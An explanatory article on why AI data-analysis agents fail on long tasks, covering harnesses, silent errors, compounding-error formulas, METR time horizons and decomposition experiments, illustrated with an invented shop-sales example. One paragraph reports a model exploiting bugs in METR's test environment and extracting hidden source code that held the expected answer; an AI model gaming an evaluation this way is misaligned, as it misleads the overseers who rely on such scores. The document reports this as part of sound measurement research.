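# Step-by-step decomposition and self-correction in AI agents, and why long data-analysis tasks fail

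## What a multi-step data-analysis agent does

A data-analysis agent is software that answers questions about data by writing code, running it and reading the output. It relies on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text one fragment (a "token") at a time. A user gives the agent a question in ordinary language and a folder of files, and expects a number, a table or a chart in return. Most such questions take more than one command to answer. The agent has to work out what the question means in terms of the files, pick the relevant rows, combine tables, compute a result, and notice if any of these steps went wrong. Published success rates on the harder tests of this ability have often been low, but it is much less clear how much this reflects a limit of the models and how much it reflects the tests or the software around the models.

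### Models, harnesses and the loop between them

Many agents now run on reasoning models, which produce working text before they answer. OpenAI calls the pieces of this text reasoning tokens and says in its developer guide that a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The model uses them to break a request down and consider more than one approach, and recent models can also reason between tool calls. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the guide recommends for most such work, rejects requests to turn reasoning off.

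A model only outputs text. It can write a line of Python, but the harness has to run it and return the result. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment, turning the model's outputs into a restricted set of actions and keeping track of the task from one call to the next. The harness also supplies the tools, prompts and memory, and limits time or steps. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. A test of an agent is therefore always a test of both together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. The same model counts as a different agent for measurement purposes if its limit changes from ten steps to a hundred.

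The basic pattern for such a system is the ReAct loop, short for "reason and act". The model writes a thought, then an action such as a piece of code. The harness carries out the action and appends the result, called an observation, to the model's context. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this loop. At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is everything it has observed and done so far. It picks its next action according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Yao and colleagues added the set of all language $L$ to the set of possible actions $A$. An action drawn from $L$ is a thought, which only adds to the context for later choices, without changing the outside world or returning an observation. Useful thoughts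 split a goal into parts, record progress, or change the plan after a surprise. Because the context includes everything the agent has done, its earlier mistakes also become input to every later choice.

The loop helped with invented facts from the start. Yao and colleagues had PaLM-540B, a Google model of that time, answer questions with access to Wikipedia and labelled a sample of its failures by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without acting, and for none when it used the loop. But reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

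### One question about a shop

In this invented example, a small shop keeps its orders in one file, its prices in a second and a short note of definitions in a third. The owner asks an agent what the shop's sales were in March. The last two columns of the table below are not in the orders file, and the agent can add them only after looking up the prices.

| Order | Date | Item | Quantity | Status | Price | Value |
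|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | mug | 10 | delivered | £8 | £80 |
| 2 | 5 March | teapot | 4 | delivered | £25 | £100 |
| 3 | 9 March | mug | 5 | refunded | £8 | £40 |
| 4 | 14 March | kettle | 3 | shipped | £40 | £120 |
| 5 | 20 March | teapot | 2 | delivered | £25 | £50 |
| 6 | 28 March | mug | 6 | shipped | £8 | £48 |
| 7 | 2 April | kettle | 1 | delivered | £40 | £40 |

The agent begins by reading the definitions. Under the shop's rule, "sales" means the value of all orders shipped or delivered, by order date, and refunded orders do not count. The agent then filters the orders, which means keeping only the rows that meet a condition. Here it keeps March orders with the status "shipped" or "delivered", leaving orders 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Next it joins the two tables, matching each order to its price by item name. Finally it aggregates, multiplying each quantity by its price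 and adding the results to get 80 + 100 + 120 + 50 + 48 = £398. In a ReAct loop this takes perhaps four turns, each with a thought, some code and a printed result.

If the agent reads the note but then filters only by month, six rows remain, including the five refunded mugs. The join works and the arithmetic is correct, but the answer of £438 is about a tenth too high, and nothing about it looks odd.

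Three of the four steps in that run were correct, and the task still failed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines three useful terms for this. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a given step is correct, whether or not the earlier steps were. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes in any step, though most benchmarks score only the final result. Horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen rate, usually 50%.

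The error can also affect later questions, because they inherit the analytical state, which is the set of definitions, filters, assumptions and intermediate results in force at any moment. If the owner then asks for the average March order, the agent divides £438 by six and reports £73.00, when the right figure is £398 divided by five, or £79.60. This is a cascade error, because the agent divides correctly but uses wrong figures from the earlier step. The total was too high and the average too low, so the owner could not correct for the mistake by assuming that the agent always overstates.

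### Decomposition, execution and self-correction

Decomposition is deciding that the owner's question has these four steps and that reading the note comes before filtering. Execution is carrying out steps that have already been decided. Sinha and colleagues draw the same distinction, calling the deciding "planning", and argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason or plan. The shop example shows how easily that happens, because an agent that never thought of opening the note gets £438, and so does an agent that planned to leave out refunds but wrote the condition wrongly. To tell the two cases apart, you have to read the transcript, the complete record of the run.

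The model does not always decompose the task itself. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025), a survey, distinguishes agents that adjust their plan as results come in from fixed workflows, where the sequence of tasks is set in advance. In a fixed workflow, the designer has already decomposed the task, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could have done so.

Self-correction is noticing a mistake and repairing it. Suppose the agent has its £438 and the harness prompts it to check its work. If the model only rereads what is already in its context, this is intrinsic self-correction, a term from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They contrast it with external feedback, which comes from people, other models, tools or other sources of knowledge. Rereading could be enough if the note of definitions is in the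 context, because the note contains the rule on refunds, but it can't supply the rule if the agent never opened the note. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the benefit of intrinsic self-correction depends on the task.

Whether feedback is external depends on where the information comes from, regardless of who started the check. If an agent decides unprompted to print the status column and finds the word "refunded", that discovery is still external feedback because the word came from the data.

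### Crashes and silent errors

Running code gives agents some feedback automatically. If the agent asks for a column named `price` and the file has `unit_price`, Python stops and prints an error that names the missing column. The harness passes this error to the model, which usually then has enough information to fix the line on the next turn. But Python only checks whether the code can run, not whether it answers the owner's question or follows the shop's definition of sales, so a filter can keep refunds or drop them without causing an error.

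A mistake like this, which produces no error message, is a silent error. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined DS-STAR, an agent with built-in repeated verification, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 580 runs that scored zero across three benchmarks, 405 (69.8%) had delivered a normal-looking but incorrect result. That is nearly four in ten of all 1,054 tasks. In one case, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without a rule for pairing the entries. Every entry in one ranking was paired with every entry in the other, which produced a tidy table of 25 rows. They also describe a filter for "United States" on a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", which matches nothing and raises no error. Catching this mistake requires a full list of the column's values, because a value missing from a short preview may appear further down.

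Joins can go wrong on a larger scale. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports a task with three files of hourly measurements that had no header row. The usual loading command treated the first measurement as column names, and the join that followed produced a table 260 times too large, again with no error. The problem was caught by a crude rule that flagged any table growing more than fivefold. Somebody had to think of that rule beforehand, whereas the error message for a missing column is built into the language.

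Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured how much error messages help a coding agent. Claude Sonnet 5, with its reasoning switched off, wrote programs to answer 30 questions, three times each, using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Given only the question and the name of the dataset, it chose wrong filters in 39 of 90 runs. A card describing the dataset's codes cut this to 4, and exactly correct answers rose from 25 to 46. Necula then allowed up to three attempts. In one version, the model was told what had failed but not whether its answer made statistical sense. In the other, it received only the original request again. Both versions ended with 69 correct answers out of 90. Nearly every program now ran, but about one in five of those that ran gave a wrong answer (23.3% with the messages, 20.7% without).

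The exact tie is partly luck, since the margin of uncertainty is about 12 or 13 percentage points either way, and short programs from a model without reasoning are very different from a forty-turn analysis. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if error messages give information about code but not about meaning. A November 2026 test of agents that build factory simulations, *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, fits this pattern. Its check that a simulation builds and runs blocked none of the 216 runs that had it. Leaving aside runs cut short by a limit, all 30 failures were silent. In half of them, the agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but left the operator on duty, which put the operator's utilisation at 0.94 instead of 0.88.

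Because so many failures were the same mistake, running the agent several times and checking whether the answers agree is a weaker defence. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared coding agents' repeated attempts at the same task and found that the silently wrong ones were nearly identical, as if they came from one fixed misreading. Another attempt can succeed after a program crashes, but if the model misreads "sales" the same way each time, five runs will all give the same wrong answer of £438.

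### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with known answers. Each task has a question, the files needed to answer it and usually an instruction on the form of the answer ("in pounds, to two decimal places"). A program compares the agent's answer with the correct one, which the agent never sees. In DABstep, a benchmark of questions about payments, the program ignores currency signs and tiny rounding differences, so "£398" and "398.00" would both pass (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025). The program marks each answer right or wrong, and accuracy is the share of answers that are right.

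Scoring only the final answer is easy and objective, but it ignores almost everything about how the agent got there. An agent that answers £438 scores zero, the same as one that crashes. The wrong total also doesn't identify the mistake, because an agent that correctly excludes the refunded mugs but wrongly includes the April kettle also gets £438.

The comparison can also be wrong. In a first run of the Eurostat test, the scoring program rejected correct answers because Necula's instructions left out two formatting details that the program required. This lowered the score in the version with error messages by 23.4 points.

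Reported accuracy also depends on how testers count repeated attempts, since the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. Either figure could be reported as a success rate, but the 75% matters more to an owner who asks once and acts on the answer.

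### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers study these failures in several ways. Some calculate how often a chain of steps should come out right if each step has a given chance of success. In controlled experiments, they can give a model a ready-made plan, or plant a mistake in its earlier work, to separate failures of execution from failures of decomposition. Benchmarks measure how often a particular model in a particular harness reaches the correct total of £398, but they don't explain the misses. Testing the same model in different harnesses shows how much the surrounding software contributes to the score. To find which step produced a wrong total of £438, researchers read transcripts of failed runs, though their findings depend on the judgement of the person or model doing the reading. Observing real work can help show whether the people who use these agents notice a wrong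 total before they act on it, which none of the tests can show.

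## What theory predicts about success over many steps

An agent that does each step correctly 99% of the time will answer the shop's four-step sales question correctly in about 96% of attempts. With the same accuracy at each step, it has only a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step analysis without a mistake, because there are many more steps where it can go wrong.

### Compounding errors

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, then a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. As Sinha and colleagues note, this rests on two simplifying assumptions. Step accuracy stays constant and doesn't depend on what happened earlier, and the agent never repairs a mistake, so a single error sinks the task. Setting $p^n = s$ and solving for $n$ gives the horizon length at success rate $s$:

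$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The table applies the formula to three levels of step accuracy and rounds horizons up to a whole step.

| Step accuracy | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 5 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps | 224 steps |

When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that single-step tests can hide progress. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on such a test, and a reader could think progress had stalled while the feasible task length grew tenfold.

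The formula can also estimate per-step accuracy from the success rate on whole tasks. An agent that completes only 10% of 50-step tasks could still be doing 95.5% of its steps correctly, since $0.955^{50}$ is about 0.10. So a low score on long tasks is not by itself evidence that an agent is bad at the steps. But it doesn't show that the agent is good at them either, because an agent that does 49 steps perfectly and fails the fiftieth 90% of the time would get the same score.

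### Adding repair

Real agents do check their work. Suppose that after each step the agent catches and fixes a share $r$ of its errors, but also spoils a share $f$ of the steps it had done correctly, by "fixing" something that was fine. Step accuracy after checking is then

$$p' = p(1-f) + (1-p)r$$

and success over $n$ steps is $(p')^n$.

An agent that makes errors on 5% of steps would complete 36% of 20-step tasks without checking its work. If it catches and fixes 60% of its errors and spoils no correct steps, its error rate falls to 2% and it completes 67%. If checking also spoils 2% of correct steps, the per-step success rate $p'$ is 0.961 and the agent completes only 45% of tasks. Most of the gain is lost, even though the agent is thirty times as likely to fix a wrong step as to spoil a correct one, because correct steps outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

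Checking helps only when $(1-p)r$ is greater than $pf$. In this example, the break-even point is a spoiling rate of about 3.2%. For an agent with 99% step accuracy, it is only 0.6%, so the same checking routine, which fixes 60% of wrong steps and spoils 2% of correct ones, would cut the agent's success over 20 steps from 82% to 62%. The same check can therefore help a less accurate agent but harm a more accurate one. This may partly explain why Stav and colleagues found that the benefit of intrinsic self-correction depends on the task.

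The repair rate also depends on the kind of error. Suppose 5% of all steps go wrong, with 2% crashing and 3% failing silently. An agent that repairs every crash but no silent errors completes 54% of 20-step tasks, and better handling of error messages cannot raise that rate.

### Where the assumptions break

Steps differ in difficulty. Imagine a 20-step analysis with 19 mechanical steps, each 99.9% reliable, and one step that the agent gets right half the time, such as realising that it should look up what the shop means by "sales". The agent succeeds 49% of the time, and doubling the number of mechanical steps lowers that only to 48%. A prediction based only on the shorter analysis's average step accuracy, about 97.4%, would be 59% for the shorter analysis and 36% for the longer one. For an agent like this, success hardly depends on the number of steps, so a horizon calculated from that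 number is nearly irrelevant.

Errors also cluster. In an extreme case, 5% of runs start with a misreading that the agent repeats at every step, and the other 95% are perfect. Step accuracy is then 95%, so the formula predicts 36% success over 20 steps, but the actual success rate is 95%. Self-conditioning, where a model's earlier errors make further ones more likely, clusters errors in a similar way. If the first error has already made the task fail, later ones can't lower task accuracy, though they make recovery less likely. But Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy declines as tasks get longer, which makes the formula too optimistic when $p$ is measured on short tasks.

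Other errors do not change the final answer. If the agent miscalculates the value of the April kettle and then filters out April, the total for March is still £398. If half of an agent's errors were harmless, a 5% error rate per step would let it get 60% of 20-step answers right instead of 36%. A benchmark that scores only the final answer counts runs with harmless errors as successes, although they do not meet the strict definition of task accuracy.

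An agent can also correct an error several steps after making it. Suppose it has a 5% chance of slipping at each step and, once it has slipped, a 30% chance at each later step of noticing and redoing the affected work. Its chance of being on track levels off at 0.30/(0.05 + 0.30), or 86%, by step 20, instead of shrinking towards zero as the task gets longer. Length then matters mainly because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make an error it never notices. If each step also has a 1% chance of such a permanent error, these errors alone bring the chance of success below 37% by step 100.

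So a real agent's success rate can be higher or lower than $p^n$. Whether $p^n$ is a useful approximation depends on the tasks, and the largest body of data on this comes from software work.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human instead of by counting steps. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, though for some tasks it relies on estimates. It then runs an agent on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

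$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a human time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. A March note by METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80% it is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human time is that of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a person who knows it well.

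Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, added in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the intervals had become so wide because the suite had few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks were more often guesses, and the best models were solving nearly all the tasks in the suite. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that suite.

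When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted runs with cheating.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents results from a new suite with longer tasks. Most of the human completion times in that suite are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

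The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people's times, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

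### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested a simple explanation for METR's curves. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Success then falls exponentially with task length, as in $p^n$ but with human minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Ord reasoned that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that longer tasks have more steps.

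If an agent's hazard, its rate of failure at each point in a task, is constant, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had measured 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so success falls off more gradually with task length than a half-life implies. Later analyses used the more flexible Weibull curve, whose shape parameter equals 1 for a constant hazard and is below 1 for a falling one. Zhao (2026) reviews this work in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Hamilton estimated shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models in 2026, and Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that it declines as a task goes on.

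Zhao shows that the curve can't support the conclusion that an agent becomes less likely to fail at each step as it gets further into a long analysis. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half 10%, and neither risk ever changes.

| Task length | Overall success | Extra failures over the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 63% | 37% |
| 20 steps | 47% | 25% |
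| 30 steps | 39% | 17% |
| 40 steps | 34% | 13% |

The last column gives the drop in success as a share of the success rate for tasks ten steps shorter. This share falls by almost two thirds, even though the chance of failure per step doesn't fall within any task. It falls because hard tasks fail early, so the successes at longer lengths come increasingly from easy ones. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with $\beta$ of 1 or less could equally come from tasks that each have a constant hazard or from tasks whose hazard rises. The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured correspond to $\beta$ between about 0.77 and 1, within that range.

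Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, all six runs of a task would have agreed only about 3% of the time. Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch could make the hazard per minute seem to fall, regardless of how it changes within a task.

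### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. With a constant hazard, completing a two-hour task twice is as hard as completing one equally risky four-hour task, because the agent has to survive four hours of risk either way. If the hazard rises within a task, the four-hour task is harder because its second half is riskier than its first. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. There were signs of a rising hazard for several of the strongest models, including all five that Zhao could test in METR's original suite. This result is fragile, because it disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer suite when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

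It also depends on the assumption that the start of a long task is as easy as the same work would be as a short task. Nobody can check this with METR's data, but Zhao tested it directly on chains of simple arithmetic, $x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$, in which each result feeds into the next. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, attempted 100 such chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 when the chain continued to 48.

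So $p$ can depend on $n$, even when the steps are identical. In a follow-up experiment, Zhao traced most of the loss to the prompt. When the prompt listed the numbers for 48 steps but asked for only 24 values, it was 144 tokens longer and accuracy fell by 11.5 points. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, tested at twice these lengths, the longer lists accounted for about half of a 31.5-point loss. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed the rest as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of short chains. This could be because the lists were shorter or because the model's earlier reasoning was removed. Restarting this way also requires an intermediate result known to be correct, which an analyst worried about silent errors doesn't have.

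These results come from two small models on a synthetic task without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. Still, a data-analysis agent faces a similar situation when a longer question comes with more files and columns. The extra data alone might make its early filters go wrong more often, and a plot of success against length would then look the same as if errors were compounding.

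### What a fitted curve leaves open

A curve of success rate against task length also doesn't show whether an agent failed at decomposition or execution. An agent that fails at one hard step can have the same success rate at a given length as one that makes small errors throughout. Better checking of routine code would help the second agent but do almost nothing for the first.

The curve also does not separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, such as a ReAct loop, Claude Code or Codex, so a longer horizon may partly reflect better software around the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists separating the two as an open measurement problem, along with the question of whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

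The kind of task also matters. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs in 2025, they found that agents struggled most where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for relevant information. The shop's question has both features, since no error message reveals a forgotten refund and the agent has to think of opening the file that defines sales. A horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence of how long an analysis the same agent could complete.

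Zhao's remedy is to use tasks that begin the same way but differ in length, and to record at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct. In the shop example, a tester could check whether exactly the right five orders remain after the filter, both when the owner wants only the March total and when that total is the first part of a forty-step report.

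## Experiments on dividing a problem and carrying out a plan

Researchers can separate bad planning from bad execution by controlling how a model gets its plan. Some vary how an agent divides a problem while keeping the model and the questions the same. Others give the model a complete plan and count the mistakes that remain.

### Teaching a model to divide a problem

The first experiments on decomposition changed only the prompt. In least-to-most prompting (2022), a model first lists simpler subproblems and then solves them in order, using each answer to help solve the next. Decomposed prompting (also 2022) sends each subproblem to a separate prompt written for that kind of work. According to *Textualized Agent-Style Reasoning for Complex Tasks by Multiple Round LLM Generation* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), some later methods dropped the planning stage because researchers worried that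 a mistake in the plan would spoil everything after it.

Liang and colleagues had a model choose one action at a time, such as filtering or aggregating, and give its evidence and an intermediate result before moving on. They compared this with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out all its reasoning at once. Across six benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 12.1 points for text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, but by 4.7 points for the stronger gpt-3.5-turbo. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the method also generates several candidates for each step and picks among them. In a closer comparison, the model wrote the same actions, evidence and results in a single response. Separate steps did better on most benchmarks, but gpt-3.5-turbo solved more problems in the two mathematics sets when it wrote everything at once.

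*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) changes the whole harness. Its agent, DOLORES, writes a short program for each question. Some lines run as ordinary Python, some call a language model to make a small judgement, and others start a new copy of DOLORES on a subproblem, which it can divide again. For example, to find which volleyball court in "the City by the Bay" has hosted the most matches that went to a tie-break, DOLORES uses a language model to identify the city as San Francisco, new copies of itself to find the courts and their match scores, and Python to pick the court with the highest count.

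The researchers compared DOLORES with four other harnesses on the same three open models and four benchmarks, all of which involve finding and combining information from documents. DOLORES came first in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, and scored 24.8% higher on average than the best rival. The size of the gain varied a lot. With Qwen3-32B, the score rose from 0.252 to 0.369 on PhantomWiki, which asks about family ties and friendships in an invented population, but only from 0.230 to 0.241 on DeepSearchQA, a web research benchmark.

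DOLORES also used 12.9 times as many tokens on average. To check whether that explained its lead, the researchers ran the best rival on each benchmark enough times to use about as many tokens, then took a majority vote. Voting hardly helped on PhantomWiki, where DOLORES still led 0.369 to 0.247. On SynthWorlds, another set of questions about an invented world, voting closed most of the gap, and DOLORES led 0.346 to 0.337.

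A language model then labelled failed runs on tasks that DOLORES had solved and at least one rival had missed. The rivals had given up too early in 78% of these runs and invented facts in 45%; some did both. In one case, a ReAct agent had to name a friend of a man's daughter-in-law. It opened the man's page, found no entry for a daughter-in-law and submitted an empty answer, although the page listed his son and the son's page listed a wife. The sample contains only tasks that DOLORES solved, so it can't show how DOLORES fails.

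DOLORES depends heavily on worked examples of decomposition that its designers put in the prompt. For each benchmark, they made up two or three typical tasks, wrote down how they would solve them, and turned these notes into five to ten examples. When they removed the examples, Qwen3-32B's scores fell by 70% on average. On SynthWorlds the score fell from 0.345 to 0.041, far below every rival harness. General written advice on how to divide a task led to lower scores than no help on all four benchmarks.

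So the harness was good at applying a kind of decomposition that people had already worked out for similar questions. In the shop, this would be like giving the agent several worked examples that all begin by opening the note of definitions. It would then probably exclude the refunds, but its success would be little evidence that it could have thought of opening the note itself. Stronger models than Qwen3-32B may need less of this help.

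### Carrying out a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues removed the need for planning. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "doubt" is −64 and "alone" is 46, the correct replies to those two words are −64 and then −18. The user's words serve as the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task requires.

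In the first experiment, seven open models answered without any reasoning text. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the formula for horizon length, this corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn.

When Sinha and colleagues tested the lookups and the sums separately, the models stayed near perfect on each over long runs. Accuracy fell slowly when a model had to keep a running total of numbers it received directly, and faster when it also had to look them up. The running total is a simple analytical state, with only one number to carry forward.

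Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. Models may get worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains, or because they condition on their earlier mistakes (self-conditioning), or both. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history has no errors, any drop since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop when a history of the same length contains more errors must come from the errors.

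Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the researchers added errors. Length reduced accuracy less in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still dropped when the history contained mistakes, so size alone did not prevent self-conditioning.

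When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Alternatively, the models may benefit because the setup deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts fresh. In that case, the benefit would come partly from the harness. Consistent with this second explanation, models that didn't reason before answering also did better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in view.

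That remedy works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. A data-analysis agent may need other information from earlier turns. If its harness drops old turns to hide a mistaken filter, it may also drop the shop's definition of sales.

Asking the models to recheck their earlier totals at every turn was less successful. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

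The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn, without tools, and still get the right sum at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning text, even DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. The table below shows the September 2025 results with reasoning text. Its last column converts each length into an error rate per addition, assuming that every addition is equally likely to go wrong and that one mistake makes the final sum wrong.

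| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models have all had successors since, so the numbers are mainly useful for showing how much the models differed. A test of single additions would have shown almost no difference, because all four models scored above 99.8% at that task.

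Sinha and colleagues read labelled records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work. They judged that something similar happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). Typically, the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experimental results, because an agent can repeat itself for other reasons and nobody edited the histories to check whether self-conditioning was the cause.

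### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sinha and colleagues designed their task partly in response to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple that gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The models had to write out every move.

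Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, along with OpenAI's o3-mini, and sampled 25 answers for each model and puzzle size. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens, but reasoning helped on medium-sized ones. Beyond some size, which differed between models, accuracy fell to zero with or without reasoning. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were still well below their token limits. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving ability and that their reasoning could scale only so far.

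In their most telling experiment, they put the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as further evidence of weak reasoning, but it also suggests that finding the method had not been the main obstacle on these two puzzles. Sinha and colleagues point out that models that make many correct moves before their first mistake seem to have the plan already.

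A constant chance of error per move, compounded over many moves, can look like a sudden loss of ability as disks are added. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. But compounding can't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, so its chance of error per move was not constant.

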